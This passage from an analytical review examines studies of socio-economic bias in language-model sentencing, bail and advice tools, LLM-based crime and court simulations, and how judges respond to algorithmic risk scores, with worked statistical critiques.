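The evidence on the other three attributes is much weaker. Only one of the 12 models in the table gave a different sentence because of the defendant's schooling, about as many as chance would produce. Four models gave different sentences for different occupations, mostly shorter ones for farmers or unemployed people.

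Two models were slightly harsher to defendants registered in another province than to local ones, and two were slightly milder. These results give little support to Hu and colleagues' argument that the models tend to mirror biases in real courts. They cite research showing that Chinese courts punish people with rural registration more severely, but their test compared local people with people from another province, not urban people with rural people. The location of the court had a more consistent effect. Five models gave sentences 1.7% to 4.5% shorter when the court was in a rural area.

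The wealth result may mean that the models were harsh on the rich rather than lenient towards the poor. The poor defendant is compared with one who has a million yuan, and no version leaves wealth out to show which explanation is right.

The savings of other people in the case also affected sentences. GLM 4 gave sentences about 5% shorter when the victim had no savings, and nearly as much shorter when the defence lawyer had none. LFM 7B gave sentences 40% shorter when the judge had none. A judge's savings are no reason to shorten a sentence, so these models may partly be responding to an odd statement about money, whoever it describes.

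### Were the more accurate models more biased?

None of the models predicted sentences well. The average error was about 65 months, ranging from 46 months for DeepSeek R1 32B to 111 for LFM 40B. The average percentage error was 219%. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many of the predicted sentences must have been far too long.

Hu and colleagues also find that models with smaller errors had more significant biases. In their explanation, a model becomes more accurate by learning patterns from real judgments, including unfair ones. If this is right, a developer who trains a bail tool on more court records should expect its biases to grow as its accuracy improves.

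This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The measure counts significant effects regardless of size, and random answers make any effect harder to detect. LFM 40B had the largest error, the most inconsistent answers and the fewest significant biases. Across all 15 models, the correlation between error and number of biases is −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, which could easily be due to chance with only 14 models.

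The models in the study came out between January 2024 and January 2025, and most are small ones that answer without first working through a problem. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the individual percentages are a poor guide to current tools. Within that one year, neither newer nor larger models were clearly less biased.

### Why leniency in sentencing may not carry over to bail

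A model that gives penniless defendants shorter sentences might still predict that they will stay in jail before trial. Sentencing is about how much punishment someone deserves, and a judge may treat hardship as a reason for mercy. In a bail case, having no savings suggests that the defendant cannot pay a surety, so a model might be right to predict a higher chance of detention.

The instructions differ too, because Hu and colleagues told the models to act as the judge, while a defendant would ask an AI legal assistant what the judge is likely to do. A model could, without contradiction, recommend releasing the labourer and predict that a real court will hold him. A test of a legal assistant should therefore use the question defendants will ask.

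Different signs of poverty can have opposite effects within one task. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models 30,000 invented applications to American colleges and asked them to admit or reject each applicant. The models favoured applicants who qualified for a fee waiver, a direct sign of low income. Among applicants with similar academic records, a waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model. But the models also favoured applicants from richer postcodes. A postcode one-fifth higher in the income ranking raised the odds by 3% to 8%.

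If an applicant had a 20% chance of admission, a fee waiver would raise it to between 32% and 59%. Moving from the poorest fifth of postcodes to the richest would raise it to between 22% and 25%. If a bail model behaved the same way, the labourer would gain by saying he is poor and lose a little because of his address. An auditor who tested only the statement about poverty would conclude that the model favours the poor.

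A model's decisions also depend on the form of answer it is asked for. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly every applicant when it could reply only "admit" or "reject", but admitted applicants at plausible rates when it had to justify its decision in up to five sentences. Asking for reasons also generally weakened the effects of fee waivers and of being the first in the family to attend college. JudiFair asked for answers without reasons, so the same models might sentence defendants differently if they had to explain their decisions.

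A model's answers can also look sympathetic to poor people when they are only severe. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of text and can trigger actions without human review. One test uses 3,000 moral dilemmas involving underprivileged people. Annotators from the lower and upper ends of the socio-economic scale had judged whether a person in each dilemma did the right thing. Measured by ordinary accuracy, five of the eight decision models agreed more with the poorer annotators' labels than with the richer annotators' labels.

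But the poorer annotators were also harsher, answering "wrong" in 64.1% of the dilemmas, against 55.0% for the richer annotators. A model that condemned everyone would therefore agree with the poorer group 9 percentage points more often, so sharing poor people's judgments does not imply being lenient towards them.

### Indian bail cases with different faces

Basu and colleagues came closer to a counterfactual test of bail decisions by pairing Indian bail cases with photographs of American prisoners, changing the face while keeping the facts the same. They found no statistically significant gaps between Black and white men and women, although the models wrongly refused bail to men slightly more often than to women.

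This is weak reassurance, because the models made little use of the facts. Before any improvements, their accuracy was between 42% and 58%. The reported error rates imply that courts granted bail in about 63% of the test cases, a much larger share than in the Uttar Pradesh sample used to study religious bias. Always answering "granted" would therefore have been more accurate than all four models.

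Basu and colleagues also report the negative likelihood ratio:

share of people granted bail whom the model refuses ÷ share of people refused bail whom the model refuses.

A ratio of 1 means that the model's refusals give no information about what the court decided. Qwen2.5-VL had a ratio of about 0.97. It refused bail in well over 80% of cases, almost regardless of the court's decision. A model like that will treat different groups alike because it refuses bail to nearly everyone.

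After fine-tuning, with similar past cases supplied and the type of offence marked, accuracy rose to 68–76% and the ratio fell to 0.26–0.49. Basu and colleagues had deleted sentences containing words such as "granted" and "rejected" from the case descriptions so that the models could not simply read the result. This removes the most obvious clues, but the judge's wording may contain others. The study did not vary income or literacy.

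A similar test could compare labourers with salaried clerks. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 bail cases twice, and changing "clerk" to "labourer" turns 60 grants into refusals and 40 refusals into grants. The refusal rate is then 2 percentage points higher for labourers. To check whether this could be chance, the researcher looks only at the 100 answers that changed. If occupation made no difference, about 50 would change in each direction, give or take 10. A split of 60 to 40 is about as uneven as chance would usually produce, so the researcher should run more cases.

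The order of the possible answers also needs testing. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the order of the options in multiple-choice questions about people, between 0% and 72.6% of the choices changed, depending on the model. A bail test should therefore use both "grant or refuse" and "refuse or grant", because a test with only one order might measure a preference for the first option.

The test should also compare probabilities, since the forecast may shift too little to change the final answer. On ambiguous questions about people, the commercial decision model Jev answered "unknown" 99.5% of the time, but the probabilities behind its answers still leaned towards stereotypes. A bail tool that displays confidence scores could show users a similar lean even when its yes-or-no answers are the same for everyone.

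### Advice that changes with caste or location

Most defendants who use an AI legal assistant will want advice rather than a ruling. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Indian users get different advice about money when they mention their caste, religion, region, gender, disability or urban or rural location. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, estimated salaries and pay rises and suggested counter-offers and freelance prices. The 39,150 prompts describe technology workers and graduates, and matched prompts differ in only one of 87 identifiers. Half are in English and half in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common online.

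The main measure is the difference between two answers divided by their average. If a model suggests a salary of 9 lakh rupees to one person and 11 lakh to another, the gap is 2 ÷ 10 = 20%. The average gap was 20.2%, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. It was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.0% for GPT-5.4. In most models, the gaps were largest between urban and rural locations.

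These percentages don't reflect which person got the higher figure, so they can't be read as penalties against any particular group, and random variation increases them too. To see whether the same groups consistently fared worse, Nair and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 if a model ranks the groups identically every time and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most consistent rankings, but it scored only 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2 had much larger gaps and less consistent rankings.

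An inconsistent gap can still hurt someone who asks only once. If a legal assistant suggests a surety of 10,000 rupees to one man and 20,000 to his neighbour in the same position, the second may think he has no chance of raising the money. It makes little difference to him that the figures might be reversed in another conversation. The 20.2% may not apply to surety amounts, though, because surety depends on legal rules and the court's practice, while a salary suggestion has no single correct answer.

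Language changed the size of the gaps, but the direction varied by model. The average for DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish, while the average for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. A developer who tests an assistant only in English would therefore learn little about how it treats people who write in Hinglish.

A 2026 audit by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, also found large differences between leading models, with bias rates in decisions about social class ranging from 0.4% to 33.8%. A court or legal aid office would therefore need to test the exact model it plans to use and repeat the test when the supplier updates it.

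### Stated schooling and the way a person writes

Literacy can affect a model's answer in three ways, and each needs its own test. The case description may mention that the defendant has little schooling, the defendant's own words may suggest it, or the model may give a worse answer to someone who writes badly.

JudiFair tests only stated schooling, comparing people who finished at least senior high school with people who stopped at junior high or earlier. Someone who can read a bail order could be in the same group as someone who cannot read at all, so the lack of a clear effect is poor evidence about how a model would treat the labourer.

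The way a person writes can affect a model's output even if a plain statement about their background does not. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues documented covert prejudice about dialect in language models, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite as an example of bias that tests of open prejudice miss. In a legal test, the researcher would write the same account twice, once in polished language and once with the grammar and vocabulary of someone with little schooling. Both versions would need the same dates, places and events. Otherwise the polished one might get a better forecast because it is clearer about what happened, which could be a legitimate reason for the difference.

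Nair and colleagues had to solve a similar problem with Hinglish. A bilingual writer produced the Hinglish prompts, and two other native speakers independently checked that they sounded natural and meant the same as the English. In a test of literacy, people who work with prisoners, such as paralegal volunteers, could make the same checks. Voice input would avoid spelling mistakes, but it would keep the speaker's dialect and add any transcription errors.

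The third effect, on the quality of the answer, needs a different score. Suppose the labourer and the graduate both ask what to do when a court has granted bail but nobody can provide the surety. Lawyers could list the points a good answer should contain, such as asking the court to lower the amount, contacting the legal aid authority and applying for public money. If the graduate's answer contains all three and the labourer's contains only the advice to "consult a lawyer", the model has treated them unequally, even if its bail forecast is the same for both. RupeeBias cannot measure this difference because it compares numbers for which no correct answer exists.

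### When several facts change together

In real cases, poverty rarely changes only one fact about a defendant. The labourer with no savings also has an informal job, little schooling, a distant address and probably a legal aid lawyer, and his lack of savings may keep him in jail until his trial.

JudiFair's own results show how misleading a single change can be. One attribute is whether the defendant was under "compulsory measures" before trial, the Chinese legal term for official restrictions on a suspect's freedom. Most of the models with a significant effect gave such defendants longer sentences. In Phi 4, the increase was about 9%, while having no savings reduced the sentence by about 6%. If the two effects multiply,

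0.94 × 1.09 ≈ 1.02,

so a penniless defendant under restrictions would get a sentence about 2% longer than a rich defendant who was free. A test that changed only the savings would report that the model was lenient to him. Hu and colleagues did not test the two changes together, so this calculation is only an illustration.

Among the models whose effects the appendix lists, only GLM 4 gave a significantly different sentence when the defendant had an appointed lawyer instead of a private one. With an appointed lawyer, its sentence was about 2% shorter. In the Australian legal aid study, however, having a private lawyer clearly lowered the chance of jail. JudiFair changed only the description of the lawyer in the case file, while a real change of lawyer might have produced a new witness, a better argument or a different plea.

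A researcher could represent real poverty more closely by changing the four socio-economic inputs in every combination. With two values for each input, each case would have 16 versions, so 1,100 cases would require 17,600 versions, about a tenth of the number in JudiFair. This would show, for example, whether living far from court matters more for a labourer than for a graduate. The researcher would then need to weight the results by how common each combination is, because some, such as a graduate who cannot read, hardly exist.

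Nghiem and colleagues built realistic combinations of traits into their applications. They gave richer applicants better test scores on average, with a correlation of about 0.4 between scores and family income, and adjusted several other traits in the same way. Such data let researchers measure both the total gap between rich and poor applicants and the separate effect of each trait.

Whether a forecast reflects an inequality or amplifies it depends on the total gap between groups. In the district described earlier, courts detain 60 of every 100 labourers and 40 of every 100 graduates. One model could give the same forecast when only the occupation changes, but use addresses and lawyers to predict detention for 75 labourers and 35 graduates. Another could change its forecast slightly with the occupation and predict 60 and 40. The first model would pass a counterfactual test of occupation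 and the second would fail, although only the first amplifies the gap.

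## Simulated defendants and simulated courts

A counterfactual test compares single answers, but poverty usually affects a case over several steps. The labourer has to hear about legal aid, reach a lawyer, find a surety and get to court, and a failure at one step makes the next one harder. In a simulation, a researcher can send thousands of invented defendants through these steps, count how many are released, and try out a policy, such as paying for sureties, before it is used on real people. How far to trust the result depends on whether each effect came from evidence, a programmer's guess or a language model's training.

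### How to build a simulated population

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Draw the people. Each gets an income, an education and an address, in realistic proportions and combinations.
2. Give each person a legal problem, such as an arrest on a charge that carries up to three years in prison.
3. Decide what the defendants, lawyers and judges do next, using fixed rules or a language model.
4. Count the outcomes for each group, then repeat with new random draws to see how much the totals vary by chance.

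In a rule-based simulation, the programmer sets every effect, for example by giving defendants who cannot read a 50% chance of finding a lawyer. In related work, the United Kingdom's Ministry of Justice modelled changes to the legal aid means test using households from the national Family Resources Survey. It could not estimate how some of the changes would affect different groups because the survey lacked the necessary data, and it warns that it probably undercounted the people who would benefit.

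When many assumptions interact, their consequences are hard to foresee, and a rule-based simulation can show what they are. But it cannot be used to test whether literacy affects case outcomes, because the programmer has already decided that in writing the rules.

The researcher describes a character to a language model and asks what the character would do. The results come from the model's training, so they can surprise the researcher. But the training text includes research, crime reporting, fiction and prejudice, and the researcher cannot look up which of these produced a result. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that such simulations are useful mainly for finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses.

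Many simulations combine the two methods, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls the division of work between them a central design question. Some rules are necessary, for example, to simulate illiteracy. A language model playing a labourer who cannot read will still read any bail order in its instructions, so the researcher has to withhold the text until another character reads it to the labourer.

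### Who steals in Law in Silico

Wang and colleagues combined the two methods to simulate four unnamed countries, two developed and two developing. Each character gets an age from 18 to 65, a gender and a level of education, and about 96% get a job. Workers' incomes vary randomly around the typical figure for their level of education, and men earn 20% more than women. Characters without a job all get the same fixed benefit. Male and young characters are more likely to use drugs.

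A program turns these facts into a few sentences for the language model and adds a scene. In the theft scene, the character craves a luxury handbag they cannot afford, and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger spills beer on the character and shoves them, and one option is to hit him with a bottle. The table compares recorded offences per 100 people with the percentage of characters who chose the crime.

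| Country | Recorded thefts | Qwen2.5 72B, theft | Llama 3.3 70B, theft | Recorded assaults | Qwen2.5 72B, assault | Llama 3.3 70B, assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (developed) | 1.35 | 1.16% | 1.03% | 0.26 | 0.25% | 11.99% |
| B (developed) | 1.57 | 1.79% | 1.59% | 0.17 | 0.22% | 7.13% |
| C (developing) | 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 36.24% |
| D (developing) | 0.04 | 0.28% | 2.41% | 0.03 | 2.17% | 41.00% |

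Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulated rates largely match reality. Some of the numbers are very close, but the recorded rate counts all reported thefts in a population, while the simulated rate is the share of characters who would steal one handbag on one occasion. Real people may face many such temptations in a year or none. If the bag had been less attractive, fewer characters would presumably have stolen it, and the rates would have matched less closely.

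The simulated crime rates are much too high in Country D, and Llama's assault rates are much too high in almost every country. Wang and colleagues suggest that police in developing countries record a smaller share of crimes. That is probably true, but it cannot explain why 12% of the people Llama simulates in Country A attack a stranger with a bottle. This explanation also makes the simulation hard to refute, since rates that match police records count as success and higher rates count as evidence of unreported crime.

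The characters also respond to punishment more uniformly than real people do. When Wang and colleagues told Country A's characters to expect one or two years in prison for theft, none of them stole, although real people do commit crimes that carry such sentences.

### Facts or stereotypes?

In Country A, the simulated thieves had an average income of about $16,700, compared with $58,900 for everyone else. Most of this gap comes from unemployment. About 18.3% of jobless characters stole the bag, against 0.39% of those with jobs. Since 4.1% of the population had no job,

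jobless thieves = 4.1% × 18.3% = 0.75% of the population,
working thieves = 95.9% × 0.39% = 0.37% of the population.

About two-thirds of the thieves were jobless, and a rule gave them all the same low income, apparently about $4,100 a year. (The paper lists this as a monthly benefit, but that would make the thieves' average income impossible.) The thieves with jobs must have earned about $42,000 on average, compared with about $61,000 for other workers. The income gap among workers is therefore less than half the gap in the headline figures.

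Education shows a similar but less regular pattern. About 4.4% of characters who had not finished high school stole, compared with 0.4% of those with a master's degree, but characters with bachelor's degrees stole slightly more often than high school graduates.

Drug use had the most extreme effect. None of the roughly 7,500 non-users in Country A took the bag, so every thief came from the quarter of characters who used drugs. The profile contains only a few facts, and "I use drugs" most strongly suggests crime, so the model seems to have treated it almost as a requirement for theft.

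A single phrase about immigration status greatly changed how often immigrant characters stole. The standard profile does not say whether the character is an immigrant, and in the main results for Country A, 1.02% of immigrants and 1.12% of other people stole. When Wang and colleagues told the model who was an immigrant, the immigrants' rate fell to 0.14%, while the rate for other people barely changed, at 1.14%. Because the characters were drawn in the same way both times, the difference must come mainly from the model's associations with immigrants, which were favourable in this case.

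Country A's statistics resemble those of the United States, so the simulation can be compared with a real survey. *Prevalence and Correlates of Shoplifting in the United States* (2008) draws on interviews with more than 43,000 adults in 2001 and 2002. About 11.3% said they had shoplifted at some point. Shoplifting was more common among men, younger adults and people with drug or alcohol disorders, as in the simulation. But it was also more common among people with some college education and those earning more than $35,000, the opposite of what the model produced.

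This casts doubt on the simulated income gap but does not disprove it. About two-thirds of the cases happened before age 15, so a well-paid adult may have been describing a petty childhood theft, and the survey left out people in prison. The model may show the gap because it learned from reports of people who get caught, who may be poorer than people who steal in general. If so, a bail simulation built on the same model could treat the labourer's joblessness as a sign of criminality and make poor defendants look more dangerous than they are.

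### When suing costs money

In a second set of experiments, Wang and colleagues simulated a company and its three workers in an isolated town. DeepSeek's chat model played every role, including the judge and the legislator. Over four simulated months, the company tried to increase its profits, while the workers could work, negotiate, sue or strike. The researchers used a formula to score the workers' welfare, based on their cash, hours and wages and on the company's spending on safety. They ran each version of the simulation six times.

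In one version, filing a lawsuit cost $200 and counted as an absence from work. The workers' average welfare was 69.6, compared with 74.7 when suing was free. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a deterrent effect and recommend making it cheaper for workers to sue. But the workers filed slightly more lawsuits when they had to pay, 5.8 per run compared with 5.5. The welfare scores also had large standard deviations, 9.5 and 7.4. If these describe the variation between runs, the 5-point difference is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

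The fee itself can explain very little of the difference. Cash counts for about 28% of the welfare score, on a range from zero to $18,000, so each fee lowers a worker's score by

100 × 0.28 × (200 ÷ 18,000) ≈ 0.3 points.

Lost wages could matter more. But the researchers chose the weights in the formula, so the size of a harm can depend on those weights even in a language-model simulation.

In another version, the legal system was corrupt. When a ruling or new law favoured the workers, the program had a 0.7 probability of reversing it in the company's favour. The workers filed 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7.0, and the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. The rise in company lawsuits is large compared with the variation between runs, but the fall in workers' lawsuits is less certain. The researchers set the 0.7 probability, but the language model generated the company's decisions to sue more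 often. Researchers could check whether real employers also sue more where courts favour them.

The simulated workers sued 9.2 times per run when they had a positive view of the law, but never sued when the researchers told them that the law could not protect weak people and that companies always win. The characters may just have been acting out their descriptions, and a real defendant might ignore a discouraging forecast or ask a lawyer about it, so this result does not show that such a forecast would stop the labourer from applying for bail.

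### A bail hearing run by GPT-4

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) describes a system that takes a one-line description of a situation and uses GPT-4 to propose causes and outcomes, design an experiment and play the characters. In one experiment, the system simulated a judge setting bail for a defendant who had committed $50,000 of tax fraud.

The system created a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a defendant, who took turns speaking. It varied the defendant's prior convictions from 0 to 12, the number of cases the judge had already heard that day from 0 to 23, and the defendant's remorse over five levels. It ran each combination as a separate hearing, asked each judge how much bail they had set, and fitted a linear model to the answers.

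| Cause | Effect on bail | p-value or standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each prior conviction | +$522 | p = 0.012 |
| Each step up in remorse | −$1,153 | p = 0.056 |
| Each case already heard that day | −$75 | Standard error of $109, so no clear effect |

Manning and colleagues say in their introduction that remorse lowered bail, but in their later analysis they call the effect unclear. The result for convictions is also fragile, because convictions no longer had a significant effect by themselves when the causes were allowed to influence one another.

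The bail amounts are also oddly uniform, averaging about $54,400 with a standard deviation of only about $4,400. Twelve prior convictions added roughly $6,300, or 12%. The simulated judges may have started from the $50,000 in the description and adjusted it only a little, regardless of the defendant.

The experiment did not vary the defendants' wealth. It also ended when the judge set a bail amount, so it could not show who would be released. To study money bail, a researcher would need to give the defendants different amounts of savings, let them look for a surety and record who stays in jail.

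The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict all 12 effects in their four experiments without running the simulations. GPT-4 usually got the direction right, but its estimates averaged 13.2 times the size of the simulated effects, or 5.3 times with the worst overestimate excluded. The simulations therefore produced different results from the model's direct guesses, though not necessarily results closer to those of real courts. In another of the experiments, an auction, the simulated prices closely matched economic theory, but the bail hearing had no such check.

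### Changing the wording or the model

A simulation's result is more believable if it survives small changes in the setup. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. They described the same personality in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

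Ye and colleagues recommend the strictest checks when a simulation is meant to guide policy. For *Law in Silico*, these checks could start with rewriting the profiles as lists, replacing the handbag with groceries, and moving the sentence about drugs. If poor characters still steal more often, the pattern at least comes from the model and not just from one prompt.

The choice of model can reverse a result. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. The statement made 5 models more lenient on average and 15 harsher. The simulated jurors also tended to be harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own, as studies of human jurors have found. Each case had one defendant who fit a common stereotype and another who did not, such as a wealthy member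 of a minority group. This is a sensible design for simulating poverty because it keeps the simulated population from consisting only of stereotypes.

Simulating a better lawyer is harder. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) strengthened one side's role in 30 simulated Chinese civil trials and scored how closely the judgments resembled the real ones. Strengthening the plaintiff raised the score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant lowered it to 4.91. The same language model, Kimi K2.5, played the judge and gave the scores. The scores do not show whether the stronger side won more often, which a legal aid office would want to know.

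Language-model characters also tend to be too similar to one another. Most of the studies in a review cited by *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* found less variety among simulated people than among real ones. That could be a serious problem for research on access to justice, where the people who go without it may be unusual. For example, simulated labourers might all remember their court dates and have a cousin who can stand surety.

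Researchers often do not check for such problems. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, found that 15 of 35 papers had tested their simulations only by asking whether the results seemed believable. Results that reflect stereotypes can easily pass that test because many people already believe the stereotypes.

### A classroom game with an invented risk score

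*Detain/Release* (Porcaro, 2021) describes an exercise with simulated defendants, in which law students play a county judge who must release each defendant or hold them until trial. They see a charge, a distorted photograph, short statements from both sides and a risk score. The score rates the defendant as low, medium or high risk for missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent crime.

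The program generates the scores at random, without using anything else on the defendant's card. The same label stands for different percentages in different columns. A "high" risk of missing court is 7.5%, while a "high" risk of violence is 2.5%, the same as a "low" risk of missing court. The prosecutor always recommends detention if any label is high.

If a released defendant commits an offence or misses court, the player sees a newspaper headline and a "public fear" meter rises. Each detained defendant takes up space in the jail, and the game ends if the meter or the jail fills up. No headline reports that a detained person would have come to court, so the player gets feedback about mistaken releases but not about mistaken detentions.

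Porcaro taught the game with Jason Tashea at Georgetown in 2018 and 2019, and in several other classes and events. At the end, they told the students the score was mostly fake. Few participants had suspected it. Most assumed the score was imperfect and tried to work out which facts it used so they could correct for them. Even experts believed it was based on real factors. The distorted faces did not look human enough to prompt useful reflection on racial bias. Some law students treated the game as a competition.

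The participants were not quite as gullible as this suggests. The program does use the random label to set the defendant's hidden risk, with a 20% chance of switching it to one of the other levels. The real chance of missing court is therefore

- for people marked high, 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.1 × 5% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 6.75%,
- for people marked low, 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 5% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 3.25%.

The label predicts missed court dates in the game, even though the students' theories about how it works are wrong. They would make a more serious mistake by detaining everyone marked high risk for missing court, since about 93 out of 100 would have returned to court.

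The Berkman Klein Center's *Detain/Release* (2019), a short summary of the game, concludes that the presence of a risk tool can change a judge's decisions, whatever the tool's quality. The game teaches that idea well but provides little evidence for it. Porcaro describes the observations as anecdotal and reports no comparison between players who saw scores and players who did not.

### A gap made by one assumption

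A small rule-based example shows how directly an assumption can produce a gap. Take 1,000 defendants who can read and 1,000 who cannot, all arrested on the same charge. The programmer assumes that 80% of the readers and 50% of the non-readers find a lawyer in time for the bail hearing. The programmer also assumes that 70% of people with a lawyer go home, compared with 40% of those without one. Then:

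- readers who go home = 800 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.4 = 640,
- non-readers who go home = 500 × 0.7 + 500 × 0.4 = 550.

The simulation predicts a gap of 9 percentage points, although no judge treated anyone differently for being unable to read. The gap is the product of the two assumed differences:

gap = difference in finding a lawyer × effect of having one = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Changing either assumption changes the gap.

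| Readers' advantage in finding a lawyer | Lawyer adds 0 points to the chance of release | Lawyer adds 10 points | Lawyer adds 30 points | Lawyer adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 points | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 50 points | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

Finding a 9-point gap in real court data would not prove that the original assumptions were right. A 45-point advantage in finding a lawyer and a 20-point effect of having one also give 9 points, as do an 18-point advantage and a 50-point effect. These versions predict different benefits from legal aid policy. If a legal aid camp finds lawyers for 100 more people who cannot read, 30 more of them go home in the original version, 20 in the second and 50 in the third.

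To set the first number, someone would have to record, for everyone arrested, whether they can read and when they first speak to a lawyer. Prison records would again miss the people who went home. The records should also include income, charge and distance from court, since people who cannot read are often also poor. An experiment would better separate the effect of illiteracy from the effects of these other factors. A legal aid authority could send someone to read the papers aloud to a random half of the arrested people who cannot read, then compare how many in each half find a lawyer.

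Surveys can supply part of this. The Victoria Law Foundation's *Access to just this* uses Australia's Public Understanding of Law Survey, which covers unmet legal needs and people's ability to deal with legal problems. It also reports that nearly 40% of Australians in poverty are ineligible for legal aid, so a simulation that gave every poor defendant a free lawyer would badly misrepresent Australia.

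Estimating the second number requires causal evidence about how lawyers affect bail. The study of Indian prison clinics found more favourable case outcomes but no detectable change in how often judges granted bail. If that also holds at first hearings, the table's column of zeros could be the correct one, and the labourer's difficulty finding a lawyer would not explain why he stays in jail.

Even with good data, the predicted gap would be uncertain. If a survey of 200 readers and 200 non-readers found the assumed 80% and 50%, the 30-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points. If the effect of having a lawyer were 30 points, the predicted gap would range from about 6 to 12 points.

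A researcher can use the same survey to check a language-model simulation by comparing how often characters who can and cannot read find a lawyer. If that difference is 60 percentage points in the simulation but 30 in the survey, the simulation will overstate the gap in release, predicting 18 points instead of 9. The researcher would then know to correct the step in which characters find a lawyer.

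## What judges, lawyers and litigants do with predictions

Like players of *Detain/Release*, real judges, lawyers and defendants must decide what to do with a prediction. They can follow it, ignore it, or interpret it in a way its developer never intended. Their response may leave an accurate tool with no effect or make a seemingly harmless one damaging. Researchers have studied judges most closely, including in one experiment that varied the defendant's job and schooling.

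### The same score for a labourer and a technician

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges to sentence a fictional man to probation, jail or prison for a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of his case, chosen at random. In some versions he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Some versions also included risk assessment information, and his risk rating was the same whatever his job.

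The table gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the paper at length.

| | Relatively poor defendant | Relatively affluent defendant | Poor minus affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |
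| Change | +15.4 points | −15.1 points | 30.5 points |

Judges were more lenient with the labourer than with the technician when they did not see the risk information, and harsher with him when they did. This reversal held after the researchers controlled for each judge's sex, race, politics and jurisdiction.

Skeem and colleagues explain the result by noting that judges usually consider both how much someone deserves blame for a past crime and how likely they are to commit a new one. A poor defendant's hard life can partly excuse an offence but also make another seem more likely. The risk information may have shifted the judges' attention from blame to risk. Stereotypes may also have led them to find the same score more alarming when it belonged to a labourer. This explanation is plausible, but the four percentages don't measure what the judges were thinking.

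The size of the effect is uncertain. If about 85 judges read each version, the 95% range for the 30.5-point swing is roughly 10 to 51 points. The researchers had also tentatively expected the risk information not to change how judges treated the two men, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

A bigger worry is that all 340 judges sentenced essentially the same man, which adding more judges would not fix. If something about this case, such as its connection with drugs, made casual labour look suspicious, the result would appear to be an effect of poverty in general. Skeem and colleagues chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or incarceration, with a moderate to high risk of reoffending, because a defendant's background is most likely to matter in such cases. They expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people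 involved.

The result may also differ for bail. A bail hearing is not supposed to punish anyone, so the labourer's poverty should not make the judge more lenient, and a risk score would have less leniency to reduce. The Delhi bail orders suggest that blame may matter in practice anyway.

### Real bail hearings in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) separately scores an American defendant's risk of missing court, of new criminal activity and of new violent criminal activity. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the court's resources, to produce a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a signed promise. For *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2020) gave the judge the scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases in Dane County, Wisconsin,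 and withheld them in the others. They believe this was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges.

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the trial covered 1,891 cases and found no significant effect on the rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Separate analyses by gender and race also found no significant effect.

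Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. This sounds like a lot of influence, but people can agree with advice that they would have followed without hearing it. Suppose that a tool recommends a signature bond for 80 of every 100 defendants, and a judge who never sees the tool grants one to 75 of every 100. Even if the two choose completely independently, they will agree in

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of cases.

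The useful comparison is between cases where the judge saw the recommendation and cases where the judge did not. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, makes this comparison. It also tries to estimate how the PSA would have done alone, which is harder because a judge decided every case in the trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tool's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the judges' own decisions and recommended cash bail more often than necessary. If so, judges who ignored the tool may have spared some defendants bail they could not afford.

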